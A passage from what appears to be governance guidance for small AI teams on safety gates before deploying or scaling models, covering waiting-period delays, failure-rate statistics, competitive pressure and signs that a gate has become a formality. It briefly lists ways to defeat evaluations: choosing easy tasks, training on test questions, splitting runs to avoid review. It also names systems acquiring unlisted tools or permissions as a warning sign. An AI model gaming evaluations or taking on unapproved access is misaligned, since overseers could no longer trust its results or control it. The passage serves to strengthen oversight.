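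Repeated waits do add up, however. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to study companies that wait before using each new model for their own AI research. They forecast that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. They consider these delays short, and explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Each delay is still more than twice the length of one wait, presumably because every new model has its own wait. The forecast concerns the AI industry's leaders, but a small team that trains a new model every month should expect its delays to accumulate too.

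A team can also obey the rules while defeating their purpose. It could choose easy tasks for the 60 runs, train the model on the test questions, or divide a large run into steps too small to trigger a new evaluation. The gatekeeper can prevent much of this by choosing a third of the tasks in secret and comparing every new model with the last one that passed, instead of the last one the team trained. No set of rules covers every case, which is another reason to give the gatekeeper a general power to stop.

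False stops are unavoidable. A system that fails seriously in 1% of runs may be acceptable on an isolated computer, but Gate 2 would reject it 45% of the time. The team could cut that to 24% by testing more and allowing one serious failure in 93 runs. A system with a 5% failure rate would still pass only 5% of the time. Reading the extra 33 records would cost $3,300. The team has to choose this version before testing, and the allowed failure should not be one that could have killed somebody.

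Competitors may keep going when a team stops at a gate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants developers to adopt common limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, though its proposal leaves the exact threshold open. An eight-person team can't organize an industry, but an investor or cloud provider that backs 20 small teams could require the same gates of all of them, which would at least remove the disadvantage within that group.

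A team that hears about a rival has good reason to recalculate the payoff at Gate 1 but little reason to weaken a safety rule, because it usually can't tell how well the rival has tested its system. A strict rule will sometimes let a less careful competitor take the market, and some founders will reasonably decide that a small reduction in risk isn't worth that.

### Signs that a gate has become a formality

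A team may follow every procedure and still have a gate that stops nothing. Its members or its investor could watch for these signs:

- Every project passes. With the success rates in the decision model, about 40% of methods with one early win should pass Gate 1. If five in a row pass, either the team is much better than it assumed or the gate is too easy.
- The team has already announced a launch date or paid for computing time when the gatekeeper receives the document.
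- The gatekeeper never asks for a raw record, repeats a run or requests an extra week.
- Approvals come with conditions, and nobody can say who checked whether the team met them.
- Amendments mostly loosen the rules, or arrive just after a disappointing result.
- The system acquires tools or permissions that don't appear in any gate document.
- The dissent report contains only small complaints, or the same person always writes it and nobody changes anything in response.
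- People finish one launch and start preparing the next without time to examine what went wrong. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote those safety reports, thinks the company's sprint between launches leaves too little room for care. Robinson blames the culture, not a missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.
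- People worry about what will happen to them if they object. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, say they have become concerned that former colleagues are afraid to speak openly. OpenAI said it had dismissed them over their handling of sensitive information, which they dispute, according to the Associated Press. In a team of eight, the person who objects may also be risking a friendship.
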